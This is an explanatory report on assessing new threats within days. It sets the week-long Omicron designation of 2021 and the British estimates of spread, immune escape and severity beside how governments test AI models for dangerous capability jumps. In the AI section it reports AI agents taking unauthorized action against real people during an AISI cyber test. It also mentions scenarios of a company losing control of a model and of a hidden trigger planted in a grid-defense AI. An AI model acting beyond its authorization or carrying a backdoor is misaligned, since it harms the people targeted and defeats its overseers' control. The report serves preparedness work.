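# Assessing new threats within days: Omicron, software flaws, Fukushima and sudden jumps in AI capability

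## What it means to characterize a threat within days

Occasionally an AI company releases a model that can do something dangerous that earlier models could not, such as carrying out a large cyberattack with little human help. The government then has to decide, usually within days and with little evidence, whether to warn banks and power companies, press the developer to hold the model back, call in outside experts, or wait.

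The US government was in this position in spring 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Both models were far better than their predecessors at running large cyberattacks on their own. According to IFP, a Washington think tank that works on technology policy, the White House hastily set up a task force across several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank heads to an unplanned meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos. IFP concluded that the government was largely unprepared, but it was arguing for a bigger federal testing budget, so that conclusion is not neutral. Even so, it was a problem that senior officials were already acting while the agency with the most to protect could not examine the model.

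AI has had few such episodes, so planners look to fields where experts have had to assess new threats quickly for much longer. Epidemics, software flaws and industrial accidents all begin with somebody noticing something odd, and officials want answers before the evidence is in. Sometimes they get them, as when the Omicron variant of the coronavirus went from an odd test result to an official "variant of concern" in a week.

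### The five questions

Characterizing a new threat means working out what it is, how it works, how widespread it is and how much harm it can do. Laboratory staff who find an unfamiliar virus sequence have detected something but not characterized it, because they don't yet know how much it matters. The same is true of an engineer who sees a model pass a test that every earlier model failed.

The work comes down to five questions, which take a different form in each field.

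| Question | New virus variant | Software flaw | Reactor accident | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Which mutations it carries | Which programs and versions have the flaw | Which parts of the plant have failed | Which abilities are new |
| How does it work? | What the mutations do to infection and immunity | How an attacker triggers it | What is overheating or leaking, and why | Whether the ability comes from the model, its tools or its computing budget |
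| How far has it spread, or what is exposed? | Where it circulates, and its share of cases | Which machines run the program | Who lives where the radioactive material may go | Who can use the model, and which systems they could reach |
| How bad are the consequences? | The chance of hospital treatment or death | What an attacker gains | The radiation doses people receive | The harm that realistic misuse could do |
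| What should be done now? | Vaccinate, restrict contact, wait | Patch, disconnect, watch for attacks | Shelter, evacuate | Restrict access, warn defenders |

Ideally, people would decide what to do now only after answering the other questions, which are factual, but they can rarely wait that long.

The answers also arrive at different speeds. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI's list of publications shows that it first released an incident report on what it had found and what it was doing about it. On 23 October it published a separate examination of why the model, Mythos 5, had behaved this way. So AISI could tell the public what had happened, and begin to act, before it could explain the cause. This was a fairly easy case, since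 the institute was investigating its own test.

### Reasoning from past cases

Using epidemics or reactor accidents to predict how an AI emergency will go is a kind of reference class reasoning. The forecaster picks a set of similar past cases (the reference class) and uses how often an outcome occurred among them as the starting estimate for the new case. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), defined the method in much the same way and complained that people were claiming its authority for many looser comparisons.

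Choosing the class is the hard part. To estimate the chance that a certain plane will crash, one could count crashes among all aircraft, aircraft of that make, or aircraft that one airline has flown in the past ten years, and each count would give a different number. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the method with Amos Tversky, discussed this problem in a conversation quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023). He deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford, who he guessed would advise picking more than one class and looking at the statistics of each. The forecast is probably about right if the statistics agree, and needs more thought if they don't.

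A jump in AI capability, meaning a sudden rise well above the earlier trend, fits several classes of threat, but none of them well. As with a software flaw, the danger lies in code that many people may be able to run. As with a reactor accident, one company holds most of the information. Well-documented emergencies are few, and people remember them partly because they were dramatic, so any inference from them to AI is closer to analogy than to statistics. A past case can still show which of the five questions held the experts up and why, and one can then ask whether the same obstacle exists for an AI model.

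### How governments test AI models

AI's closest equivalent to a laboratory test is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The simplest kind gives a model hundreds of questions and scores the answers automatically. Others give the model software tools and a long task, such as a simulated attack on a computer network. AISI also runs studies that measure how much a model helps people, some of them novices, when they attempt potentially harmful tasks.

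The result depends a good deal on how hard the testers work at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes the usual techniques: writing prompts that make the model break a task into steps, giving it a command line or internet access, generating many answers and keeping the best, or having several copies criticize one another. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. A tester who skips this work may report that a model cannot do something that a skilled attacker would get it to do.

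A model's test results also depend on its computing budget, which testers measure in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, describes a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. For narrower cyber tasks, AISI estimated the length of task that the leading models could complete four times out of five. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

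If a score is still rising when the testers stop, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Extra computation does not always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model that AISI tried levelled off within the usual amount of computation, so the ordinary score was probably close to the true one. But the effect is large in hacking, where a model can check its own work and try again. A success there in the first week is solid evidence that the ability exists, while a failure may only mean that the testers have not yet used enough computation.

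Two government bodies do most of the testing in the AI cases. One of them, AISI, is a research organization within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It has been building its evaluation team since November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, according to a note to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Leading companies let it test models before public release, and it assessed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in that model's first week. The institute stresses that its tests do not certify a model as safe, and it keeps some results secret because of their content.

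The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It too began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its mandate toward national security risks and foreign AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a statement of 5 May 2026, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can also measure capabilities the safeguards would block. The new agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from 2024, and CAISI had since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps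 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

CAISI is by far the smaller of the two. IFP put its budget at about $15 million, part of it a loan, and estimated that it would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. IFP also calculated that the United States would be spending $850 million if it devoted the same share of its total government budget to AI testing as Britain does.

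### Plans borrowed from other emergencies

Researchers were drafting plans for an AI emergency well before Mythos. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, where experts have to prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come. In their three scenarios, a company loses control of a model that is speeding up AI research, a foreign state steals such a model, or people bypass the safeguards of a freely downloadable model and can use it to develop biological weapons. For each scenario, they worked through how the federal government might find out and what it could still do.

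Wasil and colleagues base many of their recommendations on practices in other fields. They would put government auditors inside AI companies, much as nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants. Officials could also interview staff at AI developers, perhaps monthly, as auditors do in nuclear security and aviation, since employees are often the first to notice a new ability. The paper's proposed permanent office for AI emergencies is modeled on the White House's pandemic office.

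Wasil and colleagues divide preparedness into detection, when information about a threat reaches officials; escalation, when officials recognize the danger and pass the information upward; and response. Characterization falls somewhere within escalation rather than having its own stage, but the failures that worry them there are of a different kind. A junior official may not know whom to tell, or a senior one may not see why an AI that does AI research is a security matter.

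Their timetable leaves little room for it either. Within the first 48 hours, they would have the government halt the model's development, secure its weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run it) and bring AI and security experts together. The halt, which is the most drastic step, would come no later than the meeting where experts could say whether it was needed. This is defensible in their scenario, because the warning signs are already strong and a few days' delay might be fatal. It would be a lot to ask of a government if the signs were less clear. For emergencies in general, they assume that officials may have only "days or weeks" to respond effectively.

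*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues), which the Institute for Law & AI and two other research groups produced in November 2025, is more concerned with who would do the work. It counts rapid assessment of a model's capabilities among a crisis team's tasks, and assumes that the government would need outside experts within days or weeks. The government could not get them that fast, because even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, and the highest security clearances take from six months to more than a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had slightly over 20 staff at the time.

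Their main remedy is a reserve corps of specialists who keep their ordinary jobs, get their clearances in advance and train together, perhaps twice a year. The pay and job protections would resemble those of military reservists. A possible model for the legal authority is the Department of Homeland Security's surge force, which sends federal employees from other jobs to help after disasters. The corps would have gaps because full clearances go only to US citizens, and a large share of the country's AI experts are foreign.

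Responders may not be able to wait for a full diagnosis before they act. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, operators of the power grid suspect that a hostile state has planted a hidden trigger in the AI system that guards their network. Before anyone has found the trigger, they have to decide whether to leave the system on, though it may be helping the attackers, or switch it off and lose their main means of spotting attacks in the middle of a crisis.

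People who have rehearsed such a crisis ask for much the same things. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, a research organization, in which participants played senior officials advising the president during a massive cyberattack. Their top priorities included rapid AI and cyber analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan written beforehand.

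AI policy papers borrow selectively from other fields and can draw quite different lessons from the same one. Wasil and colleagues took the idea of resident inspectors from the nuclear industry. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, took a warning about public backlash. It argues that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held nuclear energy back for decades, and that an AI disaster might do the same to AI. It too calls for contingency plans so that officials can move quickly, with CAISI as the lead agency for AI risks.

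All these proposals set a short deadline because they assume the harm would develop quickly. That assumption doesn't show how quickly experts can work out what they are facing. Evidence for that has to come from cases in which they tried.

### Judging an early assessment

Hindsight makes a lucky guess look like knowledge and a sensible judgment that turned out wrong look like carelessness. For each early statement, one therefore has to establish exactly what the speaker claimed, when they said it, how confident they were, and what later proved true.

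The exact claim matters because similar sentences can carry very different risks of error. If testers report that a model can complete a certain attack, and it later completes a harder one, their report is still correct, but it would have been wrong if they had said the attack was the most the model could do. The date of a claim shows what evidence was available, so that nobody faults a statement from the third day for missing data that arrived on the twentieth.

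Assessors often state their confidence in only a word or two. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading closed American models. They called the result a preliminary assessment. If later tests led to a different conclusion, that would be a smaller failure than if they had made the same claim without the word "preliminary".

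What later proved true can be the hardest of the four to establish, because some questions never get a clear answer. A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. If officials evacuate a town and nobody there falls ill, the forecast of illness may have been wrong, or the evacuation may have worked. Only public statements can be checked this way. Since AISI and other agencies withhold sensitive findings, officials may have known more in the first week than the record shows, or they may have made mistakes that nobody outside has seen.

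## Omicron: from a strange genome to a variant of concern in a week

In early November 2021, South Africa was recording only 100 to 200 new coronavirus cases a day, after a wave of infections with the Delta variant had died down. The first odd test result turned up around then, about two weeks before a South African laboratory first read the genome of a new variant spreading in the country, on 19 November. The case is famous for the week that followed. By 26 November, the World Health Organization (WHO) had named the variant Omicron and declared it a "variant of concern", its most serious category.

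### The missing gene

Laboratories diagnose COVID-19 mostly with PCR tests, which detect short stretches of the virus's genetic material in a swab. One widely used test targets three genes, including the S gene, which holds the instructions for the spike protein that the virus uses to enter human cells. If a mutation has altered the targeted stretch of the S gene, the test will miss that gene but still find the other two. The patient still gets a correct positive result, and scientists call the pattern S-gene target failure.

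On 4 November Alicia Vermeulen, a junior scientist at the private company Lancet Laboratories, saw this pattern in a single positive test and told her manager, according to Sguazzin's *How a missing gene led South African scientists to find omicron*, a Bloomberg article. Her colleagues saw it several more times over the next week. AFP's *Inside the South African lab that discovered Omicron* (2021) reports that the laboratory noticed 22 such tests, mostly from around Pretoria.

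The pattern doesn't identify a variant by itself, because the mutation behind it is fairly common. In *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (2022), the main scientific account of the discovery, Viana, Moyo and colleagues explained that the cause here was a small deletion in the S gene, which the earlier Alpha variant also had. Where Alpha was common, the pattern usually meant Alpha. But South African scientists had not seen Alpha since August, and Delta, which had caused the latest wave, normally lacks the deletion. Either Alpha had come back or something new was spreading, so the laboratories prioritised these samples for whole-genome sequencing.

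The odd test result was therefore informative only because scientists already knew which variants were circulating. Scientists in a country that seldom sequenced samples could not have ruled out Alpha.

### From 19 to 26 November

On Friday 19 November Raquel Viana, Lancet's head of science, had the genomes of eight samples missing the gene, all from 14 to 16 November. All eight were the same heavily mutated virus. *How South African scientists spotted the Omicron COVID variant* (Cocks, 2021) reports that she wondered at first whether something had gone wrong in the process. The National Institute for Communicable Diseases (NICD) in Johannesburg repeated the work over the weekend. Its scientists also suspected a mistake until they remembered how sharply cases had risen that week.

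Lancet had picked its eight samples because the S gene was missing, so finding the new variant in all eight showed what was causing the odd results but not how common the variant was. To estimate that, the scientists needed samples that nobody had selected in this way. They sequenced 32 routine samples from several places in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg and Pretoria, and found the variant in 29. If those 32 were a fair sample, the true share was probably between 75% and 98%, so the variant had already displaced Delta in the province. Ordinary PCR results, which covered many more patients, also suggested that the variant was widespread. By the 24th, more than two-thirds of Gauteng's positive tests were missing the S gene.

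Botswana had meanwhile found the virus in a different way, by sequencing a random selection of positive samples, as its laboratories do every week. On 17 and 18 November they found four strange genomes in samples taken on the 11th from foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission. Scientists told the health ministry on the 22nd and the next day uploaded the genomes to GISAID, a database where laboratories worldwide share virus sequences. NICD entered its own data the same day and found that Botswana and Hong Kong, where a traveller from South Africa had tested positive, had the same virus, so laboratory error was no longer a plausible explanation.

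On Wednesday the 24th the new virus got a scientific name, B.1.1.529, and South African officials notified WHO. They announced the discovery on Thursday, when the country recorded 2,465 new cases. WHO held an online session that day, *COVID-19 Social media Q&A* (2021). Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead on COVID-19, said there that scientists had fewer than 100 complete genomes and that the variant was "under monitoring". Her colleague Mike Ryan added that WHO had not fully assessed any threat. WHO's advisory group on virus evolution met on Friday, and WHO designated Omicron a variant of concern the same day.

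### What experts could read from the genome

Scientists first examined Omicron's ancestry. Viruses pick up small copying errors as they spread, so scientists can place a new genome on a family tree by comparing it with those already on file. Omicron sat at the end of a long branch, with no close relatives. It had not descended from Delta, although many scientists had expected the next variant of concern to do so. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comments about two SARS-CoV-2 variants*, Ravi Gupta of Cambridge and François Balloux of University College London both inferred that it had probably evolved during a long infection in one person. Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research estimated from small differences among the first genomes that Omicron had emerged in late September or early October. In December, Viana and colleagues used 553 genomes to estimate a date of 9 October.

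Experts could also look up many of Omicron's mutations. WHO's advisory group keeps a list of mutations and their known or suspected effects, according to *An early warning system for emerging SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Subissi, von Gottberg and colleagues, 2022). The list is useful because the same mutations keep arising independently in different variants. Omicron had more than 30 mutations in the spike protein, including 15 in the part that attaches to human cells.

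Jesse Bloom of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center had only a list of Omicron's mutations, but he expected antibodies to lose more of their power against it than against any other major variant, while keeping some. He explained why in Science's *'Patience is crucial'*. Many of the most important antibodies against the virus fall into three classes, each of which recognizes a slightly different site on the spike. Scientists had long worried about mutations that disguise one of these sites, and Omicron had changes at all three. The first laboratory tests in December supported Bloom's expectation.

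Predicting how easily the virus would spread was much harder. Researchers had studied many of the mutations one at a time, but mutations can strengthen or cancel one another's effects. Balloux pointed to a pair that scientists had almost never seen together and said that transmissibility was difficult to predict. The earlier Theta variant had several of the most worrying mutations but hardly spread. Subissi and colleagues concluded that genomic data alone cannot establish that a variant is of concern.

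The genome was of almost no use for predicting severity, the chance that an infection leads to hospital treatment or death. Omicron was less virulent than Delta, and Subissi and colleagues think this was most likely due to chance.

### WHO's answers on 28 November

Two days after the designation, WHO's *Update on Omicron* (2021) went through the main questions one by one.

| Question | WHO's answer | Status |
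|---|---|---|
| Does it spread more easily? | Not yet clear. Cases were rising where it circulated, but perhaps for other reasons | Unknown |
| Does it cause more severe illness? | Not yet clear. Hospital admissions were rising, perhaps only because more people had caught the virus | Unknown |
| Does it reinfect people more easily? | Possibly, on limited evidence | Suspected |
| Do vaccines still work? | Studies under way; vaccines "remain effective against severe disease and death" | Unknown for Omicron |
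| Do tests detect it? | PCR tests do; studies of rapid tests under way | Known for PCR only |
| Do treatments work? | Corticosteroids and IL-6 receptor blockers will; others need assessment | Known for those two only |

WHO could be firm about PCR tests and the two treatments because those answers didn't depend on how Omicron behaved in people. Laboratories had already tested more than 100 samples by PCR and found the other target genes intact. The treatments calm the patient's immune response and don't act on the virus, so mutations in the spike were unlikely to affect how well they worked.

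The sentence on vaccines is the weakest because WHO wrote it in the present tense, without limiting it to Delta, when it had no data on how vaccinated people fared against Omicron. A few days earlier, South Africa's genomic surveillance network (NGS-SA) had been more careful and had worded its claims as forecasts. Its *Frequently asked questions* (2021) about the new variant called partial immune escape likely, meaning that the virus could infect some people whom vaccination or earlier infection would otherwise protect. It also said that vaccines were likely to still prevent most hospital treatment and death.

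It was too early to judge Omicron's severity. Many of the first known cases were university students, who tend to have mild illness whatever the variant, and people who need hospital care are usually admitted some time after they test positive. WHO expected assessing severity to take from days to several weeks.

On the same day, WHO rated the global risk from Omicron "very high", although it knew of no deaths linked to the variant, according to Bloomberg's *Omicron could fuel surges with severe consequences, WHO says* (2021). The rating was about what might happen, and even a fairly mild virus can overwhelm hospitals if enough people catch it at once.

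### A finding or a precaution?

WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021), the announcement of 26 November, defines a variant of concern by what has already been found about it. The variant must be spreading in several countries and making up a growing share of cases. A comparative assessment must also have "demonstrated" a link to a harmful change of global significance in how the virus spreads, how ill it makes people, or how well vaccines, tests and treatments work.

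Omicron didn't clearly meet that standard. Only days before, NGS-SA had written that the variant did not yet meet the criteria for a variant of concern, or even for the lesser category, a variant of interest. WHO's own grounds were tentative. It said that preliminary evidence "suggested" a higher risk of reinfection, and that the speed at which the variant was turning up in tests meant it "may" have a growth advantage, which means spreading faster than other variants for whatever reason. Two days later, WHO said it still didn't know whether Omicron was more transmissible.

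Chance could also have explained Omicron's rapid spread. Andersen recalled an outbreak at a university in San Diego in which a few superspreading events, where one person infects many others, led to thousands of cases of a single strain that was no more infectious than the rest. South Africa had so few cases in early November that a few similar events could have made Omicron look much more infectious than it was. Andersen suspected that this explained much of its apparent advantage. He was wrong, but nobody could have shown that on 26 November.

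WHO's one real observation was that in Gauteng the share of tests coming back positive had risen from under 1% at the start of November to 16% in the week of the 21st, just as the new virus replaced Delta. The definition of a variant of concern includes any "detrimental change in COVID-19 epidemiology", and this was arguably one, whatever the cause. But the evidence came mostly from one province, and the global threat was still a forecast. The designation is therefore best understood as a precaution based partly on a small finding.

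Designating Omicron a variant of concern was a sensible precaution. WHO asked governments to sequence more samples, report cases and study the variant, which would have caused little disruption if Omicron had failed to spread widely, like Theta. The travel bans that many countries imposed were far more disruptive, and Ryan had warned against them the day before the designation. Omicron had reached 87 countries by 16 December, so WHO was right to worry about its spread.

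### How long it really took

Viana and colleagues note that WHO designated Omicron a variant of concern within three days of the first genome being uploaded on 23 November. But several laboratories already knew by then that they had something new, and the designation came seven days after Viana's first sequences on the 19th.

The period before that was longer. The earliest confirmed Omicron sample dates from 8 November (WHO's first announcement gave the 9th), 11 days before Viana had her first sequences. The virus had by then probably been circulating for about a month. If suspicion began with Vermeulen's odd test on 4 November, the designation came 22 days later. But that test predates every confirmed case, so the odd result may have come from an early Omicron infection that nobody sequenced or from some other cause.

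An even earlier hint came from wastewater around Pretoria, where the amount of virus rose sharply at the very end of October, according to Lister and McKenzie in *How South African scientists discovered Omicron*. But a return of Delta could just as well have raised the total amount of virus.

The sequencing machines caused very little of the delay. Reading a genome takes roughly 24 to 48 hours, according to Business Insider. Lancet's scientists took about a week to collect enough odd samples to avoid raising a false alarm, and about another week to get them sequenced. In Botswana, where nobody knew there was any reason to hurry, the four samples waited six days for the weekly run, and another five days passed between sequencing and upload.

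Viana and colleagues later estimated that infections in Gauteng were doubling about every 2.8 days, which would multiply them about fifteenfold in 11 days. Dutch scientists afterwards found Omicron in a sample from 19 November, so the variant was already in Europe on the day Viana first saw its genome.

Earlier variants were designated months after they were first documented, according to a STAT article quoted in KFF Health News' *Researchers Begin To Work On Omicron, Investigate Symptoms*. In some cases scientists had used that time to study them. With Omicron they had a week, which is largely why WHO had to answer "not yet clear" to the questions people most wanted answered.

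## Omicron: estimating spread, immune escape and severity in December 2021

The UK confirmed its first Omicron infection on 27 November 2021, the day after WHO designated Omicron a variant of concern. Over the next four weeks, much of the evidence on the questions WHO had left open came from England. English laboratories ran huge numbers of PCR tests, many of them with the kit that fails to detect Omicron's S gene, and analysts could use National Health Service numbers to link positive tests to people's vaccinations and hospital visits.

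Within about ten days, researchers had a rough idea of how fast Omicron was spreading. By mid-December they had also measured how well it infected people who were immune to earlier variants. There was no usable British estimate of severity until 22 December, when Omicron was already dominant in England.

### Doubling every two days

On 7 December, the British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) discussed a first estimate that infections in England were doubling about every three days, according to the minutes (*Ninety-eighth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 07 December 2021*, 2021). SPI-M-O, SAGE's modeling subgroup, put the growth rate at around 0.4 a day and the doubling time at around two days in its *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021).

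If infections grow exponentially at a rate r, their number after t days is the starting number multiplied by e^(rt). The number has doubled when e^(rt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / r. With r at 0.4, this is 0.693 / 0.4, or about 1.7 days, which SPI-M-O rounded to two. At this growth rate, infections rise by about 49% a day (e^0.4 is 1.49) and multiply sixteenfold in a week, compared with fivefold if they doubled every three days.

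SAGE's first figure seriously underestimated how fast Omicron was spreading. Paton, Overton and Ward (2022), in *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron (B.1.1.529) in England*, later calculated that likely Omicron cases had been doubling every 1.56 days on 5 December, two days before SAGE met. SAGE's margin of error had allowed for slower growth, with high confidence that the doubling time was no longer than five days. Even so, SAGE was right that Omicron was growing so fast that ministers had to consider restrictions urgently.

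Growth is the easiest property to measure because it takes little data. Each day, analysts only had to count the positive tests that detected the S gene and those that didn't. They could estimate growth even if testing missed most infections, as long as the share missed stayed fairly steady.

### What growth could not show

A variant can outgrow its rival because it passes more easily from person to person or because it can infect people whom the rival cannot. Early case counts don't distinguish between the two. Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, explain why with the simplest standard model of an epidemic, in which

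r = βS₀ − γ.

Here β is the rate at which an infected person would infect others if everyone were susceptible, S₀ is the share of the population that is susceptible at the start, and γ is the rate at which people recover. Greater transmissibility raises β and immune escape raises S₀, but the two affect growth only through their product, βS₀.

Suppose that growth is 0.4 a day and people stay infectious for seven days, so that γ is 1/7. Then βS₀ must be about 0.54. Half the population could be susceptible, with β at about 1.1, or a quarter could be susceptible, with β at about 2.2. The two epidemics would look identical in the first weeks, but they would peak at very different heights. In this model the share of people infected at the peak is

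S₀ × [rρ − ln(rρ + 1)] / (rρ + 1),

where ρ is the infectious period. That gives about 19% of the population in the first case and 10% in the second.

The two main modeling teams in Britain's SPI-M-O fitted Omicron's observed growth with different assumptions, which the subgroup's chairs compared in *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021). The University of Warwick team assumed that Omicron was two to four times as transmissible as Delta and that a past Delta infection still gave 90% protection against it. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) team assumed that Omicron was 40% to 105% more transmissible and that past infection gave only 24% or 44% protection.

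SAGE had noted on 7 December that any plausible mixture of greater transmissibility and immune escape would lead to similar numbers of infections and hospital admissions in the near term, so the mixture hardly mattered for forecasts a few weeks ahead. But it mattered for the choice of policy. SPI-M-O's chairs pointed out that restrictions would make more difference if Omicron was spreading mainly through greater transmissibility, because restrictions reduce contact but do not restore immunity.

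### Measuring immune escape

The first evidence on immune escape came from neutralization tests, in which researchers mix the virus with blood serum from recovered or vaccinated people and measure how well the antibodies stop it from infecting cells. SAGE expected the first useful results within a week of its 7 December meeting. The early studies that Paton and colleagues cite found that such serum worked less well against Omicron. But these tests measure only what antibodies do in a laboratory, and SAGE warned that finding out how well people were protected, particularly against severe disease, would require data on infections and hospital patients.

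On 16 December, Imperial College London published *Growth, population distribution and immune escape of Omicron in England* as its Report 49. In it, Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2021) examined 6,184 Omicron cases and 142,340 Delta cases, counting a case as a reinfection if the person had also tested positive at least 90 days earlier. They compared Omicron and Delta cases among people of the same age band, sex, ethnicity, region and vaccination status who were tested on the same day. The risk of reinfection was 5.4 times as high with Omicron (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 6.0).

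For this comparison they identified Omicron from its genetic makeup rather than from PCR tests that failed to detect the S gene. People who catch the virus a second time often carry less of it, and a PCR test can then miss the S gene by chance. Using the PCR results would have counted some Delta reinfections as Omicron, making the new variant seem better at reinfecting people than it was.

The 5.4 only compares Omicron with Delta, so to estimate how much protection past infection still gave against Omicron, the Imperial team used an earlier study of UK healthcare workers. In that study, past infection had reduced the risk of another infection by 85%, leaving 15% of the risk faced by someone who had never caught the virus. Multiplying 0.15 by 5.41 gives 0.81, or 81% of that risk, so the remaining protection against Omicron was about 19%, and possibly none.

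The team's vaccine estimates relied on older figures in the same way. Among people with two Pfizer doses, the risk of a symptomatic infection being Omicron rather than Delta was 2.68 times that among unvaccinated people. The team converted such ratios with the formula

effectiveness against Omicron = 1 − ratio × (1 − effectiveness against Delta).

If two doses were 70% effective against Delta, as government analysts had estimated, they were 19% effective against Omicron. But Imperial's estimate for Delta was 56%, which put effectiveness against Omicron at minus 18% and would imply that vaccination made people more likely to fall ill. The team summarized its results as 0–20% after two doses and 55–80% after a booster. So by 16 December there was strong evidence that Omicron escaped immunity far better than Delta, but how much protection remained was much less certain.

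### Two reports on severity, six days apart

Researchers could not estimate severity until people had become ill enough to need hospital treatment. On 15 December SPI-M-O wrote that there was no strong evidence that Omicron was either more or less severe than Delta, and that gathering such evidence would take another four to six weeks.

Report 49 appeared the next day, with little data on severity. Only 24 of the 15,087 people whose positive tests lacked the S gene had attended hospital. This was 0.16%, compared with 0.67% of people whose tests detected the gene, so Omicron at first seemed four times milder. But most of the people with early Omicron infections were young, and many had tested positive only days before. After the Imperial team adjusted for age and other differences, the gap almost disappeared, with an odds ratio for hospital attendance of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.61 to 1.47).

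An interval that wide is consistent with Omicron being considerably milder than Delta or considerably more severe. The report's summary nevertheless described the result as "suggesting at most limited changes in severity", which 24 hospital visits could not support. Its discussion section more cautiously called the hospital data very limited. On 20 December the team added a warning that the crude percentages gave no information about severity.

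Two days later, *Hospitalisation risk for Omicron cases in England* (Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues, 2021), Imperial's Report 50, changed the estimate. It used data on 200 hospital attendances by people with Omicron and about 3,100 by people with Delta. All had tested positive between 1 and 14 December, and the team looked for hospital visits up to 14 days after the test. The team again compared people of the same age band, sex, ethnicity, region, vaccination status and test date. Matching on test date matters when one variant is growing quickly, because its cases are more recent on average and have had less time to reach hospital.

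The risk of attending hospital was 20–25% lower with Omicron, and the risk of staying for a day or more was 40–45% lower. The first reduction may be smaller partly because some people went to hospital for another reason and happened to have the virus. Such visits would be about equally common with either variant, so they would make a real difference between the variants look smaller, especially in a measure that included every trip to an emergency department.

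It was still unclear whether Omicron itself was milder. SPI-M-O's chairs had just distinguished between intrinsic severity, which compares people who differ only in the variant they catch, and realized severity, which compares the people each variant actually infects. Omicron infected many more people who had already had the virus, and they are less likely to need hospital treatment. It would therefore seem milder even if its intrinsic severity were the same as Delta's.

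About 13% of the Imperial team's Omicron cases were known reinfections, compared with 2.5% of Delta cases. But community testing had probably detected only a third of past infections, so the true share for Omicron might be close to 40%. When the team corrected for undetected infections, the estimated reduction in hospital attendance relative to Delta shrank from 25% to 11%, and the reduction in longer stays from 41% to 28%.

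*Comparative analysis of the risks of hospitalisation and death* (Nyberg, Ferguson and colleagues, 2022) later provided far better data, covering 1.5 million people in England who had tested positive by 9 January. Compared with Delta, Omicron carried a 44% lower risk of attending hospital, a 59% lower risk of admission and a 69% lower risk of death. People in their sixties were a quarter as likely to be admitted as with Delta, while children under 10 were about as likely. Among unvaccinated people of all ages, admission was 70% less likely, which suggests that Omicron was intrinsically much milder and that weaker vaccine protection hid part of the difference in the overall figures.

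Report 50 therefore had the direction right but underestimated the size. SPI-M-O's estimate of four to six weeks was a good forecast of when a firm answer would be possible, although it looks too pessimistic beside a report published one week later. Nyberg and colleagues extracted their data on 24 January, just under six weeks after SPI-M-O's statement.

### Why Britain hesitated over South Africa's evidence

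South Africa's Omicron wave was several weeks ahead of England's, and there were already signs there that the variant was milder. South African scientists linked national records of cases, PCR results, genomes and hospital admissions. Among people tested in October and November, 2.4% of the 10,547 whose tests did not detect the S gene, a sign of Omicron, were admitted to hospital, compared with 12.8% of the 948 whose tests did detect it. After the scientists adjusted for age, sex, province, type of healthcare and known earlier infection, the odds of admission were 80% lower with Omicron.

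The study was less clear about how sick patients became once in hospital. Omicron patients had 30% lower odds of severe disease than the few Delta patients admitted in the same weeks, but the confidence interval ran from 70% lower to 40% higher. Their odds were 70% lower than those of patients from the earlier Delta wave. That comparison included more patients, but more South Africans had acquired some immunity between the two waves.

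The scientists couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to immunity. Between 60% and 70% of South Africans had caught the virus by the end of the Delta wave, but testing had detected fewer than one in ten infections in the first two waves. Many people recorded as having no earlier infection had therefore had one.

British advisers had seen earlier, rougher versions of this evidence. On 7 December SAGE noted signs of milder illness among South African hospital patients but had low confidence in them because the patients were younger than in previous waves. SPI-M-O later listed differences between South Africa and the UK in age, vaccines, the timing of past epidemics and healthcare. Modelers advising the Scottish government also regarded assumptions based on South Africa as weak because few people there had been vaccinated (Banks, Colman and colleagues, 2024, *Modelling plausible scenarios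 for the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant from early-stage surveillance*).

Older people in England got most of their immunity from vaccines. More than 90% of those over 70 had received three doses by early January, whereas only 58% of South Africans aged 60 or over had completed the basic course by 9 December. Even if Omicron was mild in a young population with immunity from infection, it might not be as mild in an older one that relied on vaccines.

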